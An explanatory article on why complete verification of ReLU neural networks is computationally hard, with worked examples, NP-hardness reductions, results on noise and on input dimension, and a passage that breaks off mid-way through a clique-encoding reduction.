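# How input dimension and network size drive the cost of complete neural network verification

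## What does a complete verifier prove, and how is the size of its task measured?

Neural network verification proves mathematically how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some range, including untested ones. It grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and its methods could first handle networks of practical interest around 2017. The usual candidates are networks whose mistakes could cause serious harm, such as aircraft controllers or road sign classifiers. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared the available tools.

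A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, always returns either a proof of the stated property or an input that violates it. For the most widely studied networks, this problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every instance. The running time of real verifiers can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or neurons.

### Networks and properties

A feed-forward ReLU network takes d numbers as input and passes them through ℓ layers. The first ℓ − 1 are called hidden layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant called the bias, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer computes weighted sums without applying ReLU. The width n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, or in the widest one if they differ.

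This way of counting follows *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). Other authors count differently, so the same network can appear with two different depths. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the competition report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as having 300 neurons in six layers. These are six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so ℓ = 7 by the count used here.

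A property states that if an input x lies in a set X, then the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). Usually X is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is defined by linear inequalities on the outputs. For an image classifier, nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). But one can require that small changes to a given picture don't change the answer. For this property, called local robustness, X is a small box around the picture, and Y is the set of outputs in which the correct class scores higher than every other class.

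A small example makes the rest concrete. Take two inputs x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

So d = 2, n = 2 and ℓ = 2. The property is that y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square. The two neurons have only four combinations of active and inactive states, so we can work through them by hand.

| h1 | h2 | Part of the square | Output y | Largest y there |
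|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | top | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | bottom | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | left | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5.

Considering only a single linear limit loses little generality. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) encodes any combination of linear limits, joined by "and" or "or", as extra layers at the end of the network. The verifier then checks whether one output number stays positive over the whole box. For the small network that number is 2.5 − y, and its minimum over the square is the margin, 0.5.

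### Proof, soundness and completeness

The table is a proof because its four rows cover every point of the square, whereas testing checks only the points someone picks. If the limit were 1.99 instead of 2.5, the property would be false, but the inputs that break it would fill only a strip along the edge x1 = 1, about 0.25% of the square. A hundred random test points would all miss that strip about 78% of the time.

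Liu and colleagues distinguish soundness, completeness and termination in verification methods. A method is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. It terminates if it always finishes. The term "complete verifier" normally means a program with all three qualities. Methods that only approximate the network are typically sound but incomplete, because they must answer "unknown" when the approximation is too coarse.

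A search for counterexamples has the opposite weakness. It can disprove a property by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. SobolBox, one of the entrants Ladner and colleagues describe, samples the input box, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that the property holds if none of them crosses the limit. Its developer calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound".

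A failed search for counterexamples can be misleading, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *SoundnessBench*. They trained networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the standard attacks, which follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, do not find. Leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, then reported proofs of properties that the planted counterexamples made false. Bugs in the programs caused these errors; the underlying methods are sound in theory.

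Even a complete verifier without bugs has two limitations. First, it is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but that may take longer than a user can wait. The competition allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, for example, and the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within their time limits. Second, many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, whereas a computer runs the network in finite precision and rounds the results. Ladner and colleagues therefore ran every claimed counterexample through a fixed reference program. If its output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result as evidence against a rival tool that had claimed a proof.

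### Two cheap bounds, and why they fall short

Each extra neuron can double the number of rows in a table like the one above, so verifiers start with bound propagation, which takes less computation. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer, and finally for the output.

Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. On the square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 2, but h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each neuron, not which inputs produce each value.

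Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a tighter approximation, now known as the triangle relaxation. Picture a graph of a neuron's output h against its weighted sum z. The true ReLU is a bent line, flat at zero up to z = 0 and then rising at 45 degrees. Suppose bounds already show that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Draw a straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with the bent line it encloses a triangle, and the relaxation permits any point in that triangle:

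h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

All three conditions are linear, so fast standard methods can optimise over them, and every true behaviour of the neuron satisfies them. In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, and the top side of the triangle becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel because each h is still constrained by its inputs, which removes the error from interval arithmetic. The remaining excess over the true maximum comes from the triangles. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, each neuron outputs 1, but its triangle allows 1.5. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the straight lines and the true ReLU the relaxation error. In the paper's version of the relaxation, a single line h ≥ αz replaces the two lower sides,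 and the verifier tunes the slope α between 0 and 1.

The triangle relaxation is sometimes enough to prove a property. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network, also with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, whose output must stay above −5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8, which is too loose, but the relaxation proves the property. For the small network above, the bounds of 4 and 3 both exceed the limit of 2.5, so neither proves the property, and neither comes with an input that breaks the limit.

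Ehlers tightens the bound by assuming that a counterexample exists and recomputing the limits of every neuron. In the small network, an output of 2.5 or more would require x1 + 2 ≥ 2.5, so x1 would be at least 0.5 and both weighted sums at least −0.5. Redrawing the triangles with l = −0.5 lowers the bound to 2.4, which contradicts the assumption and proves the property. Each round solves two optimisation problems per neuron, and on other networks the limits can stop improving before the gap closes. A complete verifier therefore needs splitting, which closes the gap in every case. It cuts the input box into smaller boxes, or treats a neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases, and bounds each part again.

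### Activation patterns and unstable neurons

An activation pattern records which neurons are active on a given input. The four rows of the table are the small network's four activation patterns. The boundaries between them, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, are the diagonals of the square, so each pattern occupies one triangle. Within each triangle the network computes a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), which makes the triangle a linear region. Finding the largest output for a fixed pattern is an easy linear problem, so the difficulty of verification comes from the number of patterns.

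Activation patterns and linear regions do not always match one to one. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z everywhere, so its two neurons can switch state without changing the linear function. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature and gave a network with six hidden neurons that has three to seven regions, depending on the definition. The mismatch mostly matters little for estimating how much computation verification takes, because Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a network never has more linear regions than regions of constant activation pattern, at least under the definitions they use.

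A verifier rarely has to consider both states of every neuron, because the property confines the inputs to a box. If the computed lower limit of z is above zero, the neuron is active throughout the box, and if the upper limit is zero or less, it is inactive throughout. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls any other neuron unstable. On the full square, both neurons of the small network are unstable, since both ranges run from −2 to 2. On the smaller box with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both weighted sums are at least 0.25, so both neurons are active and the network reduces to y = 2·x1. Once the state of every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is affine over the box (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), and U unstable neurons give at most 2^U patterns to consider.

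Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the verifier's bounds as well as on the neuron. Suppose the small network had a second hidden layer containing one neuron with weighted sum y − 2.5. The neuron is never active, because y never exceeds 2. But a verifier whose upper bound on y is 3 computes an upper bound of 0.5 for the weighted sum and has to count the neuron as unstable. In deep networks, loose bounds in early layers create unstable neurons in later layers.

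### Three measures of size

The number of inputs, d, limits how many activation patterns can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches state across a flat cut through the input space, which is a line when d = 2. For m cuts in general position, Hanin and Rolnick quote the classical count of the pieces, C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d), where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i cuts out of m. Two lines in the plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces, matching the table. Fifty neurons give 1,276 pieces with two inputs and about 2.4 million with five. With fifty inputs or more, all 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations of states occur.

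The number of neurons and their arrangement also affect the size of the task. Competition tables usually list parameters (weights and biases), but the cases a verifier has to separate come from neurons. Froese and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of linear regions that grows in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d), for d inputs and ℓ−1 hidden layers of n neurons each. With five inputs and 300 neurons in a single hidden layer, this expression is 300^5, about 2 × 10^12. With the same 300 neurons in six layers of 50, as in ACAS Xu, it is 50^30, about 10^51. Real networks usually have far fewer regions than such bounds allow. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights, under mild conditions, the average number of activation regions in a given volume has a limit that does not depend on depth, and in their experiments training changed the count little.

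Effective input dimension is the number of input variables that a property allows to vary, which can be far below d. VGGNet16, an image classifier in the competition with 138 million parameters, takes 150,528 input values, and its properties range from changing one pixel to changing all of them. Ladner and colleagues list its effective input dimension as 150,000, which is accurate only for properties that change all or nearly all of the pixels. The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters, have only five inputs, and the networks in the TLL benchmark family, with 17,000 to 67 million parameters, have only two.

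Fixing x2 = 0 in the small network reduces the effective dimension to one, although the network still has two inputs. Both weighted sums reduce to x1, which lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs at most 1 and plain interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2. This proves the property, which the same method failed to do on the full square. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for networks with increasingly wide input layers. The paper's computed bounds on the output stayed almost equally tight at every width when only the first two inputs varied, but loosened as inputs were added when all of them varied.

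## Why is exact verification of ReLU networks NP-hard?

Checking activation patterns one at a time can take very long because there can be so many, but a cleverer method might skip most of them. Complexity theory gives evidence that no such method is fast on every network. If one were, it could also be used to quickly solve a large family of well-studied problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

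### Counterexamples are easy to check

In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows polynomially with input length, like n² or n³ rather than 2^n. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check.

The question "Does some input in X give an output outside Y?" is in NP because a counterexample can serve as a certificate. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that checking a counterexample only takes running the network on it and comparing the result with the property. The counterexample's coordinates are real numbers, however, and might need very many digits. An activation pattern can serve as the certificate instead, since the search within one pattern is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the limit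 for the small network were 1.99 instead of 2.5, "both neurons active" would be such a certificate, because it leaves only y = 2·x1 to maximise. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) observes that verification papers have been reproving this result for a decade, although it is a special case of a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985.

The safety question, "does every input in X give an output in Y?", reverses the yes and no answers. A counterexample now proves a "no", and questions of this type form the class coNP. A "yes" covers infinitely many inputs, and a proof that checks the activation patterns one by one, as the table for the small network does, can be exponentially long. Shorter proofs often exist, but if NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some true properties have no short proof of any kind.

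A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. This is usually shown by a reduction, a fast procedure that translates every instance of a known hard problem into an equivalent instance of the new one. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete. Bollig proves that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and that deciding whether the network is safe, meaning that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete. People loosely call both questions NP-hard because a fast algorithm for one would answer the other after swapping "yes" and "no". Under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, neither has a fast algorithm.

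Exact verification is NP-hard because of the ReLU. Bollig notes that if every neuron output its weighted sum unchanged, the search for a counterexample would be a single linear program.

### Turning logic into networks

The original proof uses 3-SAT as its known hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or". A literal is a Boolean (true or false) variable or its negation. For example, (X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) is a formula with two clauses. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

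Katz and colleagues build a network with one input per variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have values q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

A clause's value is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals would count three times and could make up for clauses that fail. The last layer adds the clause values. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true, so an input that reaches this total is a satisfying assignment.

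Encoding a formula is difficult because a property lets each input take any value between 0 and 1, including fractions. When every input is ½, every literal equals ½, so the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1. Without a further restriction, every formula would look satisfiable. Katz and colleagues add neurons meant to keep each input within a tiny distance ε of 0 or 1, by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition does not exclude x = ½, where the sum is 0 and therefore within the allowed range.

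The theorem survives, because other constructions do the job. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange reworked the reduction in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). In the version that Bollig teaches from their work, each input gets an extra output

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½,

which is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. The property then requires all these extra outputs to be 0.

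Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays hard for simple networks. Their reduction needs only a fixed number of layers, however long the formula. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the longer version of their paper, shows that the problem remains hard even if every weight and bias is either c or −c for one fixed number c, as long as the property can be any conjunction of linear constraints. Another reduction in that version puts no constraints on the inputs. So the difficulty doesn't depend on finely tuned weights or on a complicated input region.

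### One hidden layer and one output

These reductions use one output per variable in addition to the clause count. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. They report that earlier proofs needed either more outputs than inputs or an unlimited number of hidden layers.

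Their starting point is a problem about graphs called Positive Cut. Each edge of a graph has a weight, which may be negative, and the question is whether the nodes can be divided into two groups so that the edges running between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per node and two hidden neurons per edge. For an edge between nodes i and j with weight w, it adds

w·(ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi)) = w·|xi − xj|

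to the output. If the inputs are 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for the others, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups.

For example, consider a triangle in which the edge between nodes 1 and 2 has weight 1 and the other two edges have weight −1. The output is |x1 − x2| − |x1 − x3| − |x2 − x3|. The property "the output is never positive" holds by the triangle inequality for three points on a line, so the graph has no positive cut. If the first edge has weight 2 instead, separating node 1 from the other two nodes gives a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1, and the input (1, 0, 0) violates the property.

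Even with fractional inputs, the output can be positive only if some cut has positive weight. If we sort the input values in increasing order, each gap between consecutive values divides the nodes into those above it and those below it, which is a cut. Since |xi − xj| is the sum of the gaps between xi and xj, the output is a sum of cut weights, each multiplied by the size of its gap, which is never negative.

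Doubling all the inputs of this network doubles its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Suitable biases can move the origin to any chosen point. Froese and colleagues conclude that verification is coNP-hard for every fixed input region that contains a ball, however small, and for every limit on the output. Restricting the inputs to a small box around an image, as local robustness does, therefore doesn't guarantee an easy problem. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier theorem of Kulmburg and Althoff about zonotopes (shapes made by adding line segments together) already implied this hardness result.

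### A reduction worked in full

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a reduction from 3-SAT that also needs only one hidden layer and one output. The reduction starts from a formula with m clauses of exactly three literals each, and the network has one input xi in [0, 1] for each variable Xi. The literal Xi has the value ℓ = xi, and its negation has the value ℓ = 1 − xi.

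Each clause uses four hidden neurons. Three of them handle one literal each:

h = ReLU(ℓ − ½), with output weight 2/3.

The fourth takes the average L of the clause's three literal values:

r = ReLU(L − 1/3), with output weight −1.

The output g sums these weighted terms over all clauses. For a formula with the single clause (X1 or X2 or X3), g = (2/3)(h1 + h2 + h3) − r, and four inputs illustrate its behavior.

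| Input (x1, x2, x3) | h1, h2, h3 | L | r | Output g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | ½, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0, 0, 0 | ½ | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A true clause scores 1/3 whether one, two or three of its literals are true, because the fourth neuron subtracts the surplus, while a false clause scores 0. The point (½, ½, ½), which the plain clause neuron of Katz and colleagues wrongly counted as satisfying the clause, scores lower than a false clause, so the network needs no extra outputs to keep its inputs near 0 and 1.

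To see that this works for every formula and every fractional input, let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, and |ℓ − ½| = ½ − δ, the weighted literal neuron simplifies to

(2/3)·ReLU(ℓ − ½) = (ℓ − ½)/3 + (½ − δ)/3 = (ℓ − δ)/3.

Write D for the sum of the three δ values in a clause. Adding the three literal neurons gives L − D/3, and subtracting ReLU(L − 1/3) caps the L at 1/3. So

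clause output = min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

The term D/3 penalizes fractional inputs. We then round each input to a truth value, 1 if it is at least ½ and 0 otherwise.

If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, the clause output at the original point is at most 1/3, because the minimum is at most 1/3 and the penalty is never negative. If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, all three of its literals had values at most 1/2. Each such literal has ℓ = δ, so L = D/3 and the output is min(D/3, 1/3) − D/3, which is at most 0.

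Either way, rounding never lowers the output. At the rounded point D = 0, and each true clause gives exactly 1/3 and each false clause exactly 0. The maximum of g over the whole box is therefore reached at a true-or-false assignment, namely the one that makes the fewest clauses fail. If that fewest number is u*, the maximum is

(m − u*)/3.

A satisfiable formula has u* = 0 and a maximum of m/3, while any other formula has a maximum of at most (m − 1)/3. The property "g ≤ (m − ½)/3 on the whole box" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so a fast complete verifier would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. For example, negating some, all or none of X1, X2 and X3 gives eight clauses that cannot all be satisfied, because each of the eight assignments violates exactly one clause. Their network has 32 neurons and a maximum of 7/3, whereas a satisfiable eight-clause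 formula would have a maximum of 8/3. To check the algebra, Soltanalian built networks from 18 random formulas and maximised them with a standard optimiser. The results matched (m − u*)/3 up to rounding error.

### Random noise on the weights

The construction depends on exact numbers such as 1/3 and ½, so a little random noise in the weights might turn hard networks into easy ones. Noise has this effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which is very slow on some specially built examples but fast in practice. In 2004 Spielman and Teng explained the difference by proving that slight random changes to any example make the method fast on average. Their approach, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the instance, adds noise, and averages the running time over the noise alone.

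Soltanalian shows that adding small random noise to a network's weights and biases does not make verification easy, under the standard assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. An adversary first chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005), and the results are rounded to a fine grid and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time for every such starting network, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm with a small chance of error, which would contradict the assumption. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs.

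The proof needs unsatisfiable formulas in which every assignment fails many clauses. If some assignment fails only one clause, the maximum of g is just 1/3 below that of a satisfiable formula, and the combined effect of noise on thousands of weights could easily exceed that gap. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem of Håstad (2001), which shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum of g is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. A limit halfway between these values, at 19m/60, leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

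For a formula with m clauses, the network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases. Soltanalian bounds how far a change in each one can move the output, then adds up the bounds. At the chosen noise level, the total averages at most about 0.009m, a little over half of the 0.017m margin. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the average total stays below the margin for longer formulas. Because the many changes are independent, the total is rarely far from its average. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for the formulas of 64 or more clauses that the proof uses. Adding noise to the network and running the hypothetical fast verifier would therefore decide the original formula almost every time.

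An experiment in the paper shows how much the guarantee depends on the large gap. It combines up to 128 separate copies of an eight-clause block and measures the tolerable noise, which is the level at which the bound still guarantees the right answer in half of the random draws. If every copy has a failing clause, the tolerable noise stays almost constant, at 0.00115 for one copy and 0.00113 for 128. If only one copy has a failing clause, it drops to 0.0000085. The guarantee therefore disappears as networks with a small, fixed gap grow, and the theorem does not establish whether noise makes those networks easier to verify.

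Soltanalian notes further limits to the theorem. The noise does not change the input box or the output limit, and its level of 2^−11 is small compared with the weights. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms when the number of inputs is fixed, few neurons are unstable, the network has a special structure such as monotonicity, or training produces large margins.

Verification is believed to be harder when it must cover a range of possible weights than when noise changes the weights once beforehand. Wurm studies networks whose weights may lie anywhere in a small range, as might happen with faulty memory or analog hardware, and asks whether some choice of weights and input violates the property. The unknown weights multiply the unknown inputs, so the conditions are no longer linear. This makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities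 has a real solution, which complexity theorists believe is harder than any problem in NP. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when their weights are known.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst network of each size, so a verifier could still be fast on almost every network anyone trains. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles or graphs, and there is no obvious reason for training on images or flight data to produce similar weights. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

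Katz and colleagues drew the same distinction when they published their proof alongside a working verifier. They expected poor worst-case performance but found that the verifier could ignore many ReLUs during a search, which shrank the search space by a factor of ten or more. Their tool proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

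The theorems also describe how running time grows with problem size, so they don't determine how long verifying a particular network will take. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but proving that the time must grow exponentially requires a stronger assumption.

The proofs establish that every general-purpose verifier must be slow on some cases, and the verification competition includes a benchmark of candidates for such cases. This benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns Boolean formulas of this kind into ReLU networks, so a verifier has to solve the formula to settle the property. In the 2025 round, nnenum entered SAT ReLU, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

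Networks built from formulas are useful tests because an ordinary SAT solver can find the right answer without analysing the network. For most competition problems, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. The rules set out by Kaulen and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one, but a false proof can still go unnoticed if no rival finds the counterexample. The benchmark is a much poorer guide to speed on image classifiers or controllers, because its networks are built from logical formulas rather than trained.

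Techniques from SAT solving have improved verifiers. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, uses one called conflict-driven clause learning, which records why a branch of the search failed so that the search can skip other branches that would fail for the same reason.

All the hard networks described above have one input for each Boolean variable or graph node, so a formula with 100 variables needs a network with 100 inputs. The proofs therefore leave open whether verification is still hard when a network has few inputs. Answering that requires measuring hardness against the number of inputs, down to a single input. Soltanalian's own experiments take advantage of having few inputs. They maximise a noisy version of the 32-neuron network, which has three inputs, over a box. A maximum must occur at a point where three planes meet, chosen from the 32 planes on which a neuron switches state and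 the six faces of the box. There are only 8,436 such triples, so the program tries them all.

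## Does a small number of inputs make verification easy in theory?

If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, a verifier can decide any property in polynomial time, because the network has only polynomially many linear regions. But the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of inputs, and under standard assumptions no algorithm avoids that growth on every network.

### Counting regions layer by layer

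The number of pieces in a network with one hidden layer can be counted by adding the neurons' flat cuts one at a time. In the plane, two crossing lines make 4 pieces. A third line crosses them at two points, which divide it into three parts. Each part splits one existing piece in two, so the count rises to 7. In d dimensions, the earlier cuts also divide each new cut into parts, and each part adds one piece. Adding up these increases gives the classical formula quoted earlier, which for m cuts is close to m^d/d! when m is much larger than d. For fixed d, the count is O(m^d), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times m^d.

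Hanin and Rolnick show that the boundary of a neuron in a later layer is flat inside each activation region of the layers before it, and can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. Suppose the small network had a second hidden layer with one neuron, whose weighted sum is y − 1. In the right triangle, where y = 2·x1, the neuron switches along x1 = 0.5. It switches along x1 + x2 = 1 in the top triangle and along x1 − x2 = 1 in the bottom one. In the left triangle y is 0, so the neuron never becomes active. Its boundary has three straight segments and bends at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). It cuts three of the four triangles in two, which makes seven regions.

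The general bound follows by the same reasoning. Inside any region formed by the earlier layers, the n neurons of the next layer make n flat cuts, which divide the region into O(n^d) pieces. Each of the ℓ − 1 hidden layers can therefore multiply the number of regions by O(n^d), which gives the bound quoted earlier, O(n^((ℓ−1)d)).

### Listing every region

Froese and colleagues, in a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 and extended that September, turn this count into an algorithm. It keeps a list of regions. Each entry holds the linear inequalities that define a region, together with the weighted sums of the next layer, written as affine functions of the inputs. The list starts with one entry, the whole input space. For each hidden layer, the algorithm then does the following with every region on the list:

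1. It finds all the pieces that the layer's n boundaries create and records each piece as a set of active neurons.
2. It adds the matching inequalities to the region's description and solves a linear program to check that the piece takes up some volume inside the region. If not, it discards the piece.
3. It sets the inactive neurons to zero, applies the next layer's weights to the rest, and stores the result as a new entry.

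The first step has to avoid trying every set of active neurons. Edelsbrunner, O'Rourke and Seidel published a method in 1986 that lists the pieces directly in O(n^d) time.

For the small network, the finished list has four entries, one for each row of the earlier table. To verify a property, the algorithm solves one linear program per region, maximising the output over the part of the region inside the input box.

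The whole procedure takes time n^((ℓ−1)d), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down the network and the property. For fixed d and ℓ this is polynomial in n, but the degree can be large. With two inputs and one hidden layer the exponent is 2, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by 4. With five inputs and six hidden layers the exponent is 30, so doubling the width multiplies it by about a billion.

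Other programs move from region to region instead of layer by layer, and Stargalla and colleagues list three. The method in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) first discards every neuron whose boundary misses the input box. It then starts at one input, flips one neuron's state at a time, and uses a linear program to test whether the resulting pattern occurs. If the box is small, few boundaries cross it and the method has few regions to visit.

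### Keeping the number of inputs out of the exponent

An algorithm that runs in time N^d, where N is the size of the problem, is polynomial for every fixed d. Problems with such algorithms form the class XP. A better algorithm might run in time 2^d·N², where d affects only the factor multiplying N². If N is 1,000 and d is 10, the first algorithm takes 10^30 steps and the second takes about 10^9. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) multiplied by a fixed power of N, where f can be any function.

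One related problem, checking whether a ReLU layer is injective, does have such an algorithm. A layer is injective if no two inputs produce the same output. For a layer with d inputs, this fails exactly when some region has fewer than d independent active neurons, which is too few to determine the input. In a 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues search for such a region by assuming that one neuron after another is active. At each stage, Helly's theorem guarantees a set of at most d + 1 neurons such that every remaining input activates at least one of them, so the search needs at most d + 1 branches. Each choice adds an independent neuron, and a branch ends after d choices. The search therefore has about (d + 1)^d branches. With five inputs that is 7,776, however wide the layer is, whereas listing the regions of a layer with 300 neurons could mean considering billions.

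The same group posed the question of whether verification could have a similar algorithm as an open problem at the COLT conference in 2025. The injectivity search can abandon a branch once it has d independent active neurons, but a network's output depends on the state of every neuron, so verification has no obvious point at which to stop early.

Froese and colleagues have since shown that verification is very unlikely to have one. Their evidence rests on two standard assumptions in complexity theory.

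The weaker assumption concerns the W-hierarchy, a series of problem classes W[1], W[2] and so on. These classes are based on the problem of deciding whether a logic circuit can output "true" when exactly k of its N inputs are true. Trying every choice of k inputs takes roughly N^k attempts. The level depends on how many large gates (those with three or more inputs) a signal can pass through on its way to the output. All these classes lie inside XP, and researchers widely believe that even W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[1].

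The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with v variables in time 2^o(v), where o(v) stands for anything that grows more slowly than v. It also gives concrete lower bounds on running times. For example, it implies that no algorithm finds a clique of k nodes (a group of nodes that are all connected to each other) in a graph of V nodes in time f(k)·V^o(k), whatever the function f, so the exponent of V must grow at least in proportion to k.

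### Encoding a clique in a few inputs

Unlike the earlier hardness proofs, the new reduction needs only one input per member of the clique. The size of the graph affects only the number of neurons.

The reduction starts from the multicoloured clique problem. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to determine whether the graph contains a clique with exactly one node of each colour. Like the ordinary clique problem, it is W[1]-hard with respect to k, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the exponent in its running time must grow in proportion to k.

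Suppose a graph has three colours with two nodes each. The red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, the blue nodes 4 and 8, and the green nodes 13 and 21. The network has one input per colour, and setting the red input to 2 means choosing red node 2.

Since inputs can take any value, the network rewards them for being close to a node's number. For a node with number w and an input x, three ReLU neurons form a spike:

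ReLU(8(x − w + 1/8)) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w − 1/8)).

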